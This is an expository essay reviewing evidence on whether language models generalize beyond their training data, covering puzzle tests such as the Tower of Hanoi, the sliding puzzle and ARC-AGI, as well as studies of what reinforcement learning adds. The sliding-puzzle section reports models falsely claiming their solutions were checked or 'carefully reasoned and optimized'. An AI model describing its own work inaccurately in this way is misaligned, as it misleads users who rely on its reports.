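Zhao and colleagues believe their findings extend to large pretrained models. Their best evidence is that the failures looked much the same at every model size up to 3 billion weights. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on their puzzles, which the models solved for only 8.5% and 0.01% of new combinations, respectively.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. The models trained from scratch varied in size, but all were trained on the same narrow kind of data. The pretrained models were trained further on about three million examples (24,000 updates of 128 each) built from a few fixed patterns, which may have reinforced those patterns at the expense of more general skills. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family as Qwen3-14B, handled new combinations well after Liang and colleagues gave it much lighter and more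 varied training, although the tasks were not identical.

In the grid-map study, narrow training made one model worse at finding distant treasure. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-2B solved 64% of 10×10 maps whose treasure was further away than in the training set. After fine-tuning on routes in words and coordinates, it solved 37%, though it improved slightly at short distances. Fine-tuning on A* instead raised the figure from 64% to 76%. Two sister models started at only 12% and 18% and improved with either kind of training, so the harm is not general. But the Qwen3.5-2B result shows that a failure after fine-tuning does not prove that the original model lacked the ability.

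In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared small transformers trained from scratch with large pretrained models more directly, by giving both groups tasks from the same collection. The two groups behaved differently, and the researchers conclude that a theory of language models has to account for their data and training as well as their architecture. The theories they tested concern a single forward pass, so the results do not settle how far the difference extends to written reasoning.

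According to the mirage hypothesis, a model's success depends on the gap between its training and test data, not on its architecture or scale. Five-letter strings were new to a model trained only on four-letter strings, but frontier models are trained on text of many lengths. The controlled experiments therefore can't show where a frontier model would fail. They do show that fluent, correct reasoning on familiar problems is poor evidence that a model has learned a general rule.

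The hypothesis is also hard to refute for frontier models because their training data are secret, so its defenders can explain any success by saying that something similar must have been in the data. To make it testable, they have to specify in advance which change should cause failure, as researchers do when they test released models on altered puzzles. None of these experiments covers a wholly new subject, and the closest evidence comes from AI discoveries in mathematics.

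The experiments also lack a human comparison, since nobody has taught a person only three letter patterns and then tested them on a fourth. The board-game player has a rulebook and years of varied experience, while the smallest models in these experiments had neither. Their failures are evidence of what narrow training leaves out, and developers can change that limit by changing the data.

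## How reasoning models do on altered and unfamiliar problems

Researchers cannot see what a commercial model was trained on, but they can test it on problems that are longer or disguised versions of familiar ones, or on entirely new ones. They predict that a model that only imitates its training data will fail. Researchers have published many such failures since 2024. Later models have overcome most of them, and some of the failures were caused more by the test than by the model.

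### The Tower of Hanoi

The most cited of these tests comes from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles that become harder as one adds pieces. In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, may never put a larger disk on a smaller one, and has to get the whole stack onto the third peg. Before the largest of n disks can move, the other n − 1 have to go to the spare peg, and afterwards they have to move again to get back on top of it. The smallest possible number of moves is therefore

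M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1.

Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and twenty take more than a million.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost every time with five disks and almost never with eight. The accuracy of the other reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, also fell to near zero beyond some size. The models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles got harder, but near the point where accuracy collapsed they wrote shorter ones, although most of their 64,000-token allowance was unused. Putting the solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, made no difference.

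Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, took the results as support for an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and break down outside it. He wrote that a patient seven-year-old can learn the Tower of Hanoi, and that a system that cannot play it reliably is unlikely to lead to AGI. He conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but argued that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer. That is a reasonable goal, but it no longer compares models with humans. To show a limit that humans do not share, sceptics need a task that humans can do, and most humans cannot write out the 255 moves for eight disks without a mistake.

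### Did the models run out of space?

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that long Tower of Hanoi solutions exceed the models' output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks (40,950 tokens) but not for 13 (81,910). When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models wrote one in under 5,000 tokens, but Lawsen ran only a handful of trials.

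The limit matters for very tall towers, and Shojaee and colleagues at Apple have since dropped those with more than 12 disks. It cannot explain a collapse at eight disks, where the moves take up about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that models cut their answers short, as one did, in its words, "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40, and cutting an answer short would not explain a wrong move. The short program is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it appears in many textbooks and a model could write it from memory.

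Small random errors could add up to failure on very tall towers, but a constant error rate doesn't explain the results at eight disks. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, calculate that a model with one error in 10,000 moves would finish a 13-disk tower only 44% of the time. If Claude solved 95% of five-disk towers, it made an error on about 0.17% of moves, and at that rate it should have solved about 65% of eight-disk towers, which is more than it did. Randomness in picking tokens was not the main cause either, because DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when it always chose the most probable token.

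Models may struggle partly because a list of moves does not record where the disks are. Liang and colleagues used string puzzles to show how much accuracy depends on restating the current position. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse and struggled from four disks on, mostly because they kept making legal moves that shifted the same disks back and forth.

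Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went further and made a separate request for every single move. Their software asked the model repeatedly for the next move until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

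With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 100 million moves, so a run of a million moves has a 99% chance of containing no error. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, all 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake, and the researchers report that small models without reasoning training are good enough. The individual steps were therefore well within the models' ability. The models lacked reliability over a long run, and in this case people supplied it by designing software that divided up the task and kept track of the disks.

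### Crossing the river and stacking blocks

In Apple's River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. The models did even worse on this than on the Tower of Hanoi. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings. But Apple kept the boat at three seats as it added pairs, and the puzzle has no solution with three seats and six or more pairs. Lawsen pointed out that the models had scored zero for failing to solve these impossible cases. Shojaee and colleagues now use only the cases with fewer than six pairs and stress that the collapse began at three pairs.

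When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the puzzle, it reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. That version is easier than its size suggests, because one pair can ferry the others over one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings but no planning once the pattern is known. The hardest versions had only four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, and few sequences of crossings solve them. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much thinking a puzzle takes, and a model's collapse as that number rises does not by itself show that harder reasoning caused the failure.

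Khan and colleagues found that tools made a large difference on the same puzzle. Without them, OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes declared solvable versions "logically impossible". With a Python interpreter, it solved a version with 20 pairs and four seats. Its first plan was wrong, but its own simulation exposed the error and it found another plan that worked. GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training, used the same interpreter to carry out a wrong plan and did not detect the error.

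By 2026 the leading models needed less help. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed accurate on River Crossing as the levels got harder, while the accuracy of other models often collapsed. In Blocks World, another of Apple's puzzles, the solver must find the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro did well at this kind of task, even when the researchers removed all mention of blocks and presented the same problem as an abstract network of points and links. A model that had only memorised tricks for stacking blocks should have done worse on the abstract version.

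On other puzzles, models went from solving none to solving many within months. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) used three sets of puzzles: very hard sudokus, hard "Snowflake" puzzles and hard mazes. In April 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each attempted 200 puzzles from every set and solved none. In October Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 50 from each and solved 54% of the sudokus, all of the Snowflake puzzles and 26% of the mazes. It reached its output limit before answering on 14 of the 50 sudokus. The average sudoku took about 51,000 tokens and cost a dollar.

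### Altered school problems

In 2024 several of the same Apple researchers published GSM-Symbolic, which rewrote the word problems of GSM8K with new names and numbers. The models they tested did worse even when only the numbers changed. Adding one sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, such as a remark that some of the fruit was smaller than average, cut accuracy by as much as 65%. A pupil who understands the problem should cope with both changes. But most of those models had not been trained to produce long chains of thought, so the results mainly describe an earlier generation of models.

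A new exam can serve the same purpose as an altered one, because its questions cannot have been in older training data. Shojaee and colleagues found that models did worse on the 2025 AIME competition than on the 2024 one, although people did better, and suspected that the 2024 questions had leaked into training. Open research problems are a stronger check, since there is no published answer the model could have memorised. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. Memorised school problems cannot explain this result, but it does not show how reliably the same model would ignore an irrelevant sentence.

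### Sotala's sliding puzzle

Kaj Sotala (2025), in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, collected models' failures at tasks that looked easy given what else the models could do. One task was to solve a sliding puzzle on a three-by-three grid with six named pieces and three empty squares, getting from one arrangement to another in as few moves as possible.

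Claude 3.7 Sonnet made pieces disappear and come back, while its chain of thought repeatedly included claims that the solution had been checked. DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 all moved a piece diagonally, which the rules forbid. GPT-4.5 produced a 30-move answer labeled "carefully reasoned and optimized", but the shortest solution has 15 moves. Counting squares across and down, the six pieces start 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 3 squares from their targets, 15 in total. Every legal move changes that total by exactly one, so a solution needs at least 15 moves and must have an odd number of them, which rules out any legal solution with 30.

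The models had learned a suitable method. When Sotala first asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it named an algorithm. He then gave it the same pieces, and it wrote and ran a program that found the 15 moves. He thinks language models often have the right knowledge but do not use it unless prompted, and instead apply the nearest familiar pattern without looking closely at the problem.

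Readers who tried the puzzle in the comments reported that o1, o3 and o4-mini gave the right answer. o1 and o3 wrote a program that searches through all positions in order of distance, and o4-mini probably did the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro described that search but did not run it, and answered 23. One reader solved the puzzle by hand in plain text, with no drawing or copying. He lost track of the pieces several times and ended up 80% confident in his answer, which was correct. Another reader suggested that the task measures a feel for space, which people get from years of handling objects and models have to learn from rows of text. If so, part of the failure is closer to a problem of perception than of reasoning.

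Sotala's other examples have a mixed record. In one he quotes, o1 repeatedly lost at noughts and crosses to the same double threat. In August 2025, a reader found that GPT-5 still lost this way when it answered immediately, but blocked the threat and won with reasoning switched on. Older models could not follow an instruction to ask one question at a time. Months after the essay appeared, Sotala reported that Claude Opus 4 had found that messages were under ten sentences long but concluded that they broke a ten-sentence maximum.

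Sotala at first gave a 70% chance that reasoning models did not change the overall picture, then lowered it to at most 30% after discussing it with readers. He wrote that if future models passed all his tests, it would not change his mind at all, because developers could train for those tasks. This is fair for tasks he had just published, but it also means that only new tests, which nobody has had time to prepare for, can settle the matter.

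### ARC-AGI: tests meant to be new

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed ARC-AGI to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. In versions 1 and 2, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Version 2 uses harder rules. The organisers keep some tasks private so developers cannot train on them.

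ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small video games. At each step the player gets a 64 × 64 grid of colour codes and a list of allowed actions, but no rules and no stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score compares the number of actions the player needs on each level with the number people needed the first time they played. An agent that finishes a level by trying everything therefore scores poorly, and 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. According to The Decoder, at least two people without special training solved each of the 135 games.

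The table shows October and November 2026 results from the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. The human averages for versions 1 and 2 are the organisers' figures from 2025.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human tester | 64% | 60% | 100% (baseline) |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
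| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Costs fell along with failure rates. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov '25)* (2025) compares two models that scored 75% on version 1: an early version of o3, at $200 per task, and Gemini 3 Pro, at 49 cents. For version 2, the best guide is the foundation's own competition. It allows $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the competition's winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. Version 3 is much more expensive. A purpose-built system on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* completed the 25 public games for $2,986, or about $119 per game.

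### Why the models first failed at the games

The best model scored 0.51% when ARC-AGI-3 came out. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined how two models from that spring failed. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory too early and stick to it. In one game it mistook what it saw for a progress bar or timer, and it spent its opening moves acting on that mistake. GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on a theory at all. In a game about mirror images it identified the mirror effect but then, instead of acting on it, compared the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong. These look like real weaknesses in forming and testing hypotheses, the skill the test is meant to measure.

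Yet the software around the model accounted for much of the low score. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the private games and 13.3% on the public ones. The standard software did not carry the model's reasoning over from one move to the next, and a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly at these games. OpenAI tripled the score by keeping that reasoning and condensing the history when it grew too long. Condensing could matter because each grid has 4,096 squares, so at one token per square about 60 grids would fill a context window of 256,000 tokens.

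Zeng and colleagues used software that has the same model write the rules of the game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan by running it. With its weights unchanged, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games, up from 13%. When games went badly, they reran them at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which inflates the score, but hardly enough to explain the increase. So the model could infer the rules of unfamiliar games when software made it work methodically. Still, people designed the method with this kind of game in mind, whereas the human players had to organise their own thinking.

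Newer models need less of this support. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5, which took the lead on version 3 later in the summer, translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, something the testers had not seen a model do. In October, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter made for its developer's interface, according to EconoTimes (2026). GPT-6.2's 100% also depends on such an adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once Astra had worked out a game, it usually played about as efficiently as people do, though the foundation had expected even successful AI to need many more actions.

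### What a pass is worth

The lower half of the table gives reason to doubt that passing one version shows a general skill at new tasks. Inkling 2 Small beats the average person by more than 20 points on both versions with still grids, but scores under 3% on the games. If the first two versions measured a general skill, it should have carried over better. One explanation is that developers train on large numbers of similar grid puzzles, so only the particular rule is new to the model. Another is that the games also require long memory and exploration, which small models are bad at. The scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and the same doubt will apply to the near-perfect scores on version 3, since developers had months to build their own practice games.

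Models' results on new tests are therefore the most informative. In March 2026, untrained people could play every game in version 3 and the best models could play almost none, which gives Sotala's argument some support. The experiments with better software weaken this support without removing it. They show that models released by July already had most of the ability the games require but did not use it unaided, as in the sliding puzzle. Such failures are a problem for anyone who wants a model to do an unfamiliar job unsupervised, but they are poor evidence that the ability is missing, and the gap has narrowed with each generation.

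### How many failures still stand

The tests described here produced fourteen distinct failures. Later models have overcome eight: River Crossing, Blocks World, the sliding puzzle (with code), the repeated loss at noughts and crosses, the Snowflake puzzles and all three versions of ARC-AGI. The evidence for noughts and crosses comes from one reader's games, and the evidence for the sliding puzzle comes from a few readers' attempts.

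In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 still failed to solve nearly half of the hardest sudokus and about three-quarters of the hard mazes. Its predecessor had solved none of either six months earlier.

It is unclear whether late 2026 models still fail at the other four tasks: writing out all the moves for a tall Tower of Hanoi in one answer without tools, Apple's fourth puzzle (Checker Jumping), GSM-Symbolic's altered school problems, and following strict instructions such as asking one question at a time. The Hanoi failure is the most likely to persist in some form, since *LEAD* found in 2026 that execution errors still add up when models work through long puzzles without tools.

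## Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities the base model lacked

The reasoning models in these tests began as base models and then went through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked. This training can only reward solutions that the model itself produces. Some researchers conclude that it adds no new abilities and only makes the model more likely to produce solutions the base model could already reach. If they are right, more reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond the abilities it gained by learning to predict text.

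### Counting successes over many attempts

To find out what a base model can already do, researchers let it try each problem many times. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is 1%, then 256 attempts include a success about 92% of the time. If p is one in a million, 256 attempts include a success only 0.026% of the time, and an even chance of seeing one takes about 693,000 attempts. A researcher who draws 256 answers can therefore tell a 1% chance from a one-in-a-million chance, but in the second case will almost certainly see no success and count the problem as out of reach, as if p were zero.

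One model can have a higher average pass@k on a benchmark than another when k is small and a lower one when k is large. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while a trained model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. With one attempt per problem, the trained model leads by 50% to 1%. The base model overtakes it at 69 attempts and leads by 92% to 50% at 256.

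### The curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights, from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA families, with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They also tested programming and problems with images, where the starting models had already had some further training. The versions trained by reinforcement learning did better with one or a few attempts per problem, but the starting models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

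They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and followed its scores:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

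Most of the benefit on new problems came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss came later. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps is about 29 passes over the same 2,000 problems, so some of the loss may come from too much repetition. When Yue and colleagues tried six versions of reinforcement learning, scores on new problems at 256 attempts ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. These results are good evidence that training gained little when models had many attempts, but weaker evidence that it necessarily causes a large loss.

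The lists of solved problems show a similar pattern. The base model solved 23 of the 30 questions on AIME 2024. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On part of a programming benchmark, the trained model solved 20 problems, and its starting model had solved all but one of them.

When developers trained a model of the same size on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1, it solved more problems than its base model at every k (the number of attempts allowed per problem). The limit that Yue and colleagues describe therefore comes from the training method, since the same architecture can learn to solve more.

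### Right answers from bad reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts at each question, enough for random guessing to hit the right number about 64% of the time. They therefore removed questions that the model could guess and read the reasoning on those it answered correctly least often. Leaving out one unclear case, the base model had at least one sound solution to five of six of these questions, and the trained model to four of six.

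Checking solutions by hand can still miss ones that reach the right answer by luck. One base-model solution that Yue and colleagues print as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805 instead of 905. The method is sound, but the final answer, 73, is right only because the two errors cancel out.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. It compares Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on five mathematics benchmarks. The base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, while the trained model scored well even when its reasoning had to pass every one of several checks. The checker was a language model with 8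 billion weights, so its judgments can be wrong. Lucky answers probably explain part of the base models' lead in mathematics but little of their lead in programming, where a solution has to pass a whole set of tests.

### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. In the 2025 study ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue that it can. They report that the trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed despite extensive sampling. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the gains lasted on some difficult programming tasks and some tasks unlike the training data, while performance on other tasks plateaued.

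*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It found more questions with a verified success only before training than questions with one only after it. The two results are compatible, because training can help a model solve some new problems while making it fail at a larger number that it could solve before.

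*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens. In the paper's training runs, a 7-billion-weight model makes eight attempts at each problem. If one attempt succeeds, that suggests p is about 1/8, and at that rate 256 attempts practically always include a success. More training on the problem cannot raise pass@256, but it concentrates the model on a few favoured solutions and makes it less likely to try rarer approaches that other problems need. Between the fifth and twentieth passes over the training data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

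Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times did become solvable during this training, but the average did not show these gains because the trained model failed other problems that the base model had solved. Some of the gains and losses are due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail it 256 times in a row 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues ran a more direct test by training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. A model learns nothing from such problems under DeepSeek's formula, so they gave each wrong attempt a negative reward, which makes failed approaches less likely and untried ones more likely. This training raised pass@256 above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks.

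### Learning to combine skills

School mathematics benchmarks are a poor test of new abilities if the base model has already seen thousands of similar problems. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore invented a task in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught Llama-3.1-8B a set of 25 string operations with meaningless names such as func_16, then tested whether it could combine them. For example, if f removes vowels and g doubles every letter, f("tide") is "td" and g(f("tide")) is "ttdd". During reinforcement learning, the model saw the operations' names but not their definitions, and the only feedback it received was whether its final answer was right. The test used operations that had not appeared in this stage.

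Reinforcement learning on single operations raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but left accuracy near zero on combinations of three or more. Reinforcement learning on pairs raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on combinations of three and from 1% to 15% on combinations of four. When a model was instead fine-tuned on its own correct solutions to the same pairs, its accuracy on combinations of three never exceeded 2.6%. On combinations of five, the lead of the model trained on combinations grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024 attempts, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues saw.

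The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%, although the model had practised combining only strings. A model that had not first learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

Reinforcement learning may have added less than these results suggest. Yuan and colleagues had first fine-tuned Llama on about 116,000 single-operation examples, and more than half of its failures on combinations of three operations came from ignoring the combination altogether. Llama's original training data must have included nested functions in ordinary program code, so reinforcement learning may partly have restored a behavior that the fine-tuning had suppressed.

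Training on pairs seems to matter outside artificial puzzles too. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills did not reliably help models combine them, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training never rewarded combining skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) rewards it by joining mathematics problems so that the second uses the answer to the first. In a model with 4 billion weights, accuracy on chains of three problems was 40% after training on single problems and 69% after training on joined ones. In a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 58% and 78%. No comparable result shows that training can overcome the near-zero accuracy *OMEGA* found on most problems that needed a new strategy.

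### When training adds something new

Later experiments controlled everything the model learned before reinforcement learning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They counted a solution as correct only if both its steps and its answer were right. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on problems of that length and on those with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost always failed. Training that started with 17 to 20 operations helped less because the model solved too few problems to learn from.

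The base model also needed some earlier exposure to the subject. Zhang and colleagues changed the setting of the problems, for instance from a zoo to a school. When the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the original training data, reinforcement learning could not extend the model's skills to it. When the new setting made up 1%, reinforcement learning could do so, even for problems with 20 operations, although the original training examples in that setting had only two.

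*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) gives the clearest case of a new ability. A model learned rules for shortening strings, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", and then had to reduce a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens. The base model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest problems. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had begun to merge steps, going straight from "bae" to "a" instead of passing through "bc", although its original training data contained no merged steps. It learned to do this only if that data had shown several shortening steps in a row.

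The length limit caused much of the difficulty, so the model found shorter routes to answers that the old rules could reach with a higher limit. Still, the shortcuts were more than memorised strings. When Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on logic circuits, the model correctly used one simplification on seven of nine circuits, although nobody had demonstrated it and training had never required it.

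Other recent results are weaker or negative. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions that need two searches, the second based on the result of the first. With 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the trained model solved five that the base model never solved and failed one that the base model did solve. If training had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this favourable about one time in nine. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, reinforcement learning gave a lead of 2.1 percentage points at 64 attempts, which vanished by 256, and it did not help with programs of three or four steps. When the earlier fine-tuning had covered only single steps, reinforcement learning produced no successful combinations.

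### Is one in a million "already there"?

A language model gives every token some probability, so a base model has a nonzero chance of writing any text, including a proof that nobody has found. The claim that every solution was already in the base model is therefore literally true but uninformative, because it is just as true of a program that picks tokens at random. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, such a program would write a given 1,000-token solution about once in 10⁵¹⁷⁶ attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this problem and base their argument on 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. That makes the claim meaningful, but the base model's limit then depends on how many attempts it is allowed.

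The chance of success also matters during training. If a model makes 16 attempts each time a question comes up, then with p = 0.01 at least one attempt succeeds about 15% of the time. With p at one in a million, that happens about once in every 62,500 times the question comes up, so reinforcement learning on that question alone would hardly ever have a success to reward.

Practice on easier problems can get around this. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes how training can overcome the exponential decay that LeCun's formula predicts for long chains. If a model gets each of ten steps right 25% of the time, it completes all ten about once in a million attempts. If training on short problems raises each step to 90%, it completes all ten 35% of the time. The base model could already do every step, and training only made each one more reliable. This can still amount to creating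 a new ability, because the model now routinely solves a problem that it could not have solved before in any practical number of attempts.

Suppose a human student solves a type of problem once in a hundred tries before a term of practice and nine times in ten afterwards. Most teachers would say that she had learned to solve it. Judged by pass@256, however, the practice added almost nothing, because she already had a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 tries. Nobody seems to have tested people this way, and it would be difficult because people remember their earlier attempts, while a model's attempts are independent. Human practice may also build on existing skills in much the same way. Yuan and colleagues cite a theory from psychology that people acquire skills by combining ones they have, and Abdulsalam and colleagues compare their model's merged steps to the patterns that chess experts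 learn to see as units.

A human student has an advantage over the model when every attempt fails, because she can work out what went wrong or study a teacher's solution. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers only marks each answer right or wrong. This limits the method, but developers can supply worked solutions or easier problems, and then retrain the base model on what the trained model has learned to do.

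Nearly all this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion weights, and often from short training runs. The equivalent test for the systems that produced the mathematical proofs of 2026 would be to sample their base models thousands of times on the same problems. Only the developers can run that test, because they do not release those base models.

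## The argument that a model with fixed weights cannot keep learning

Reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities because it changes the weights. Once developers freeze the weights, the model can learn only from its context window. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that no context window is long enough to replace the kind of learning that turns a beginner into an expert.

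### Learning that builds on itself

Byrnes takes as one of his standards the deep Q network, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari video games by trial and error. For each situation s and action a, the network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect from then on. After a move, it compares the estimate with what happened:

error = r + γ × (highest Q in the next situation) − Q(s, a).

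Here r is the reward just received, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, the estimate was 2, the move earned 1 point and the best estimate in the next situation is 3. The error is then 1 + 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 1.7, and the program changes the weights to raise the estimate. This method, temporal-difference learning, corrects each estimate using other estimates that earlier updates have improved, so a million updates must be computed one after another.

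A system like this starts with random weights and can become an expert without seeing one play. Byrnes thinks the human brain learns in broadly the same way. He thinks people who want to give models better notes or longer context windows are solving a different problem, because notes help a model keep track of information but don't give it new ways of thinking. He imagines giving a man from 30,000 BC a database drawn from a thousand textbooks and asking him to design a cheaper laser scanner. The man could look up the safety limit for pulsed lasers, but he wouldn't know what a laser is. He would need years of study before the database was useful to him.

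### Copying a learner

Suppose a transformer watches a deep Q network learn the game Breakout over a million steps and trains to predict its next move. The developer then freezes the transformer and lets it play by choosing the move it considers most likely. Would it keep improving over the next ten million moves, until it played better than anything it had seen the network do? Byrnes says it would not, even if its context window held all ten million moves. His argument runs roughly as follows:

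1. The deep Q network improves because each update changes its weights and prepares the ground for the next.
2. The transformer's weights are fixed, so it can respond to experience only through its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from the text or moves in its context window.
3. To go on improving as the network would, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight updates in those activations.
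4. No practical training run will produce a transformer that can do this.
5. Imitation can therefore copy what a learner does at the stages it has shown, but not the way it goes on learning.

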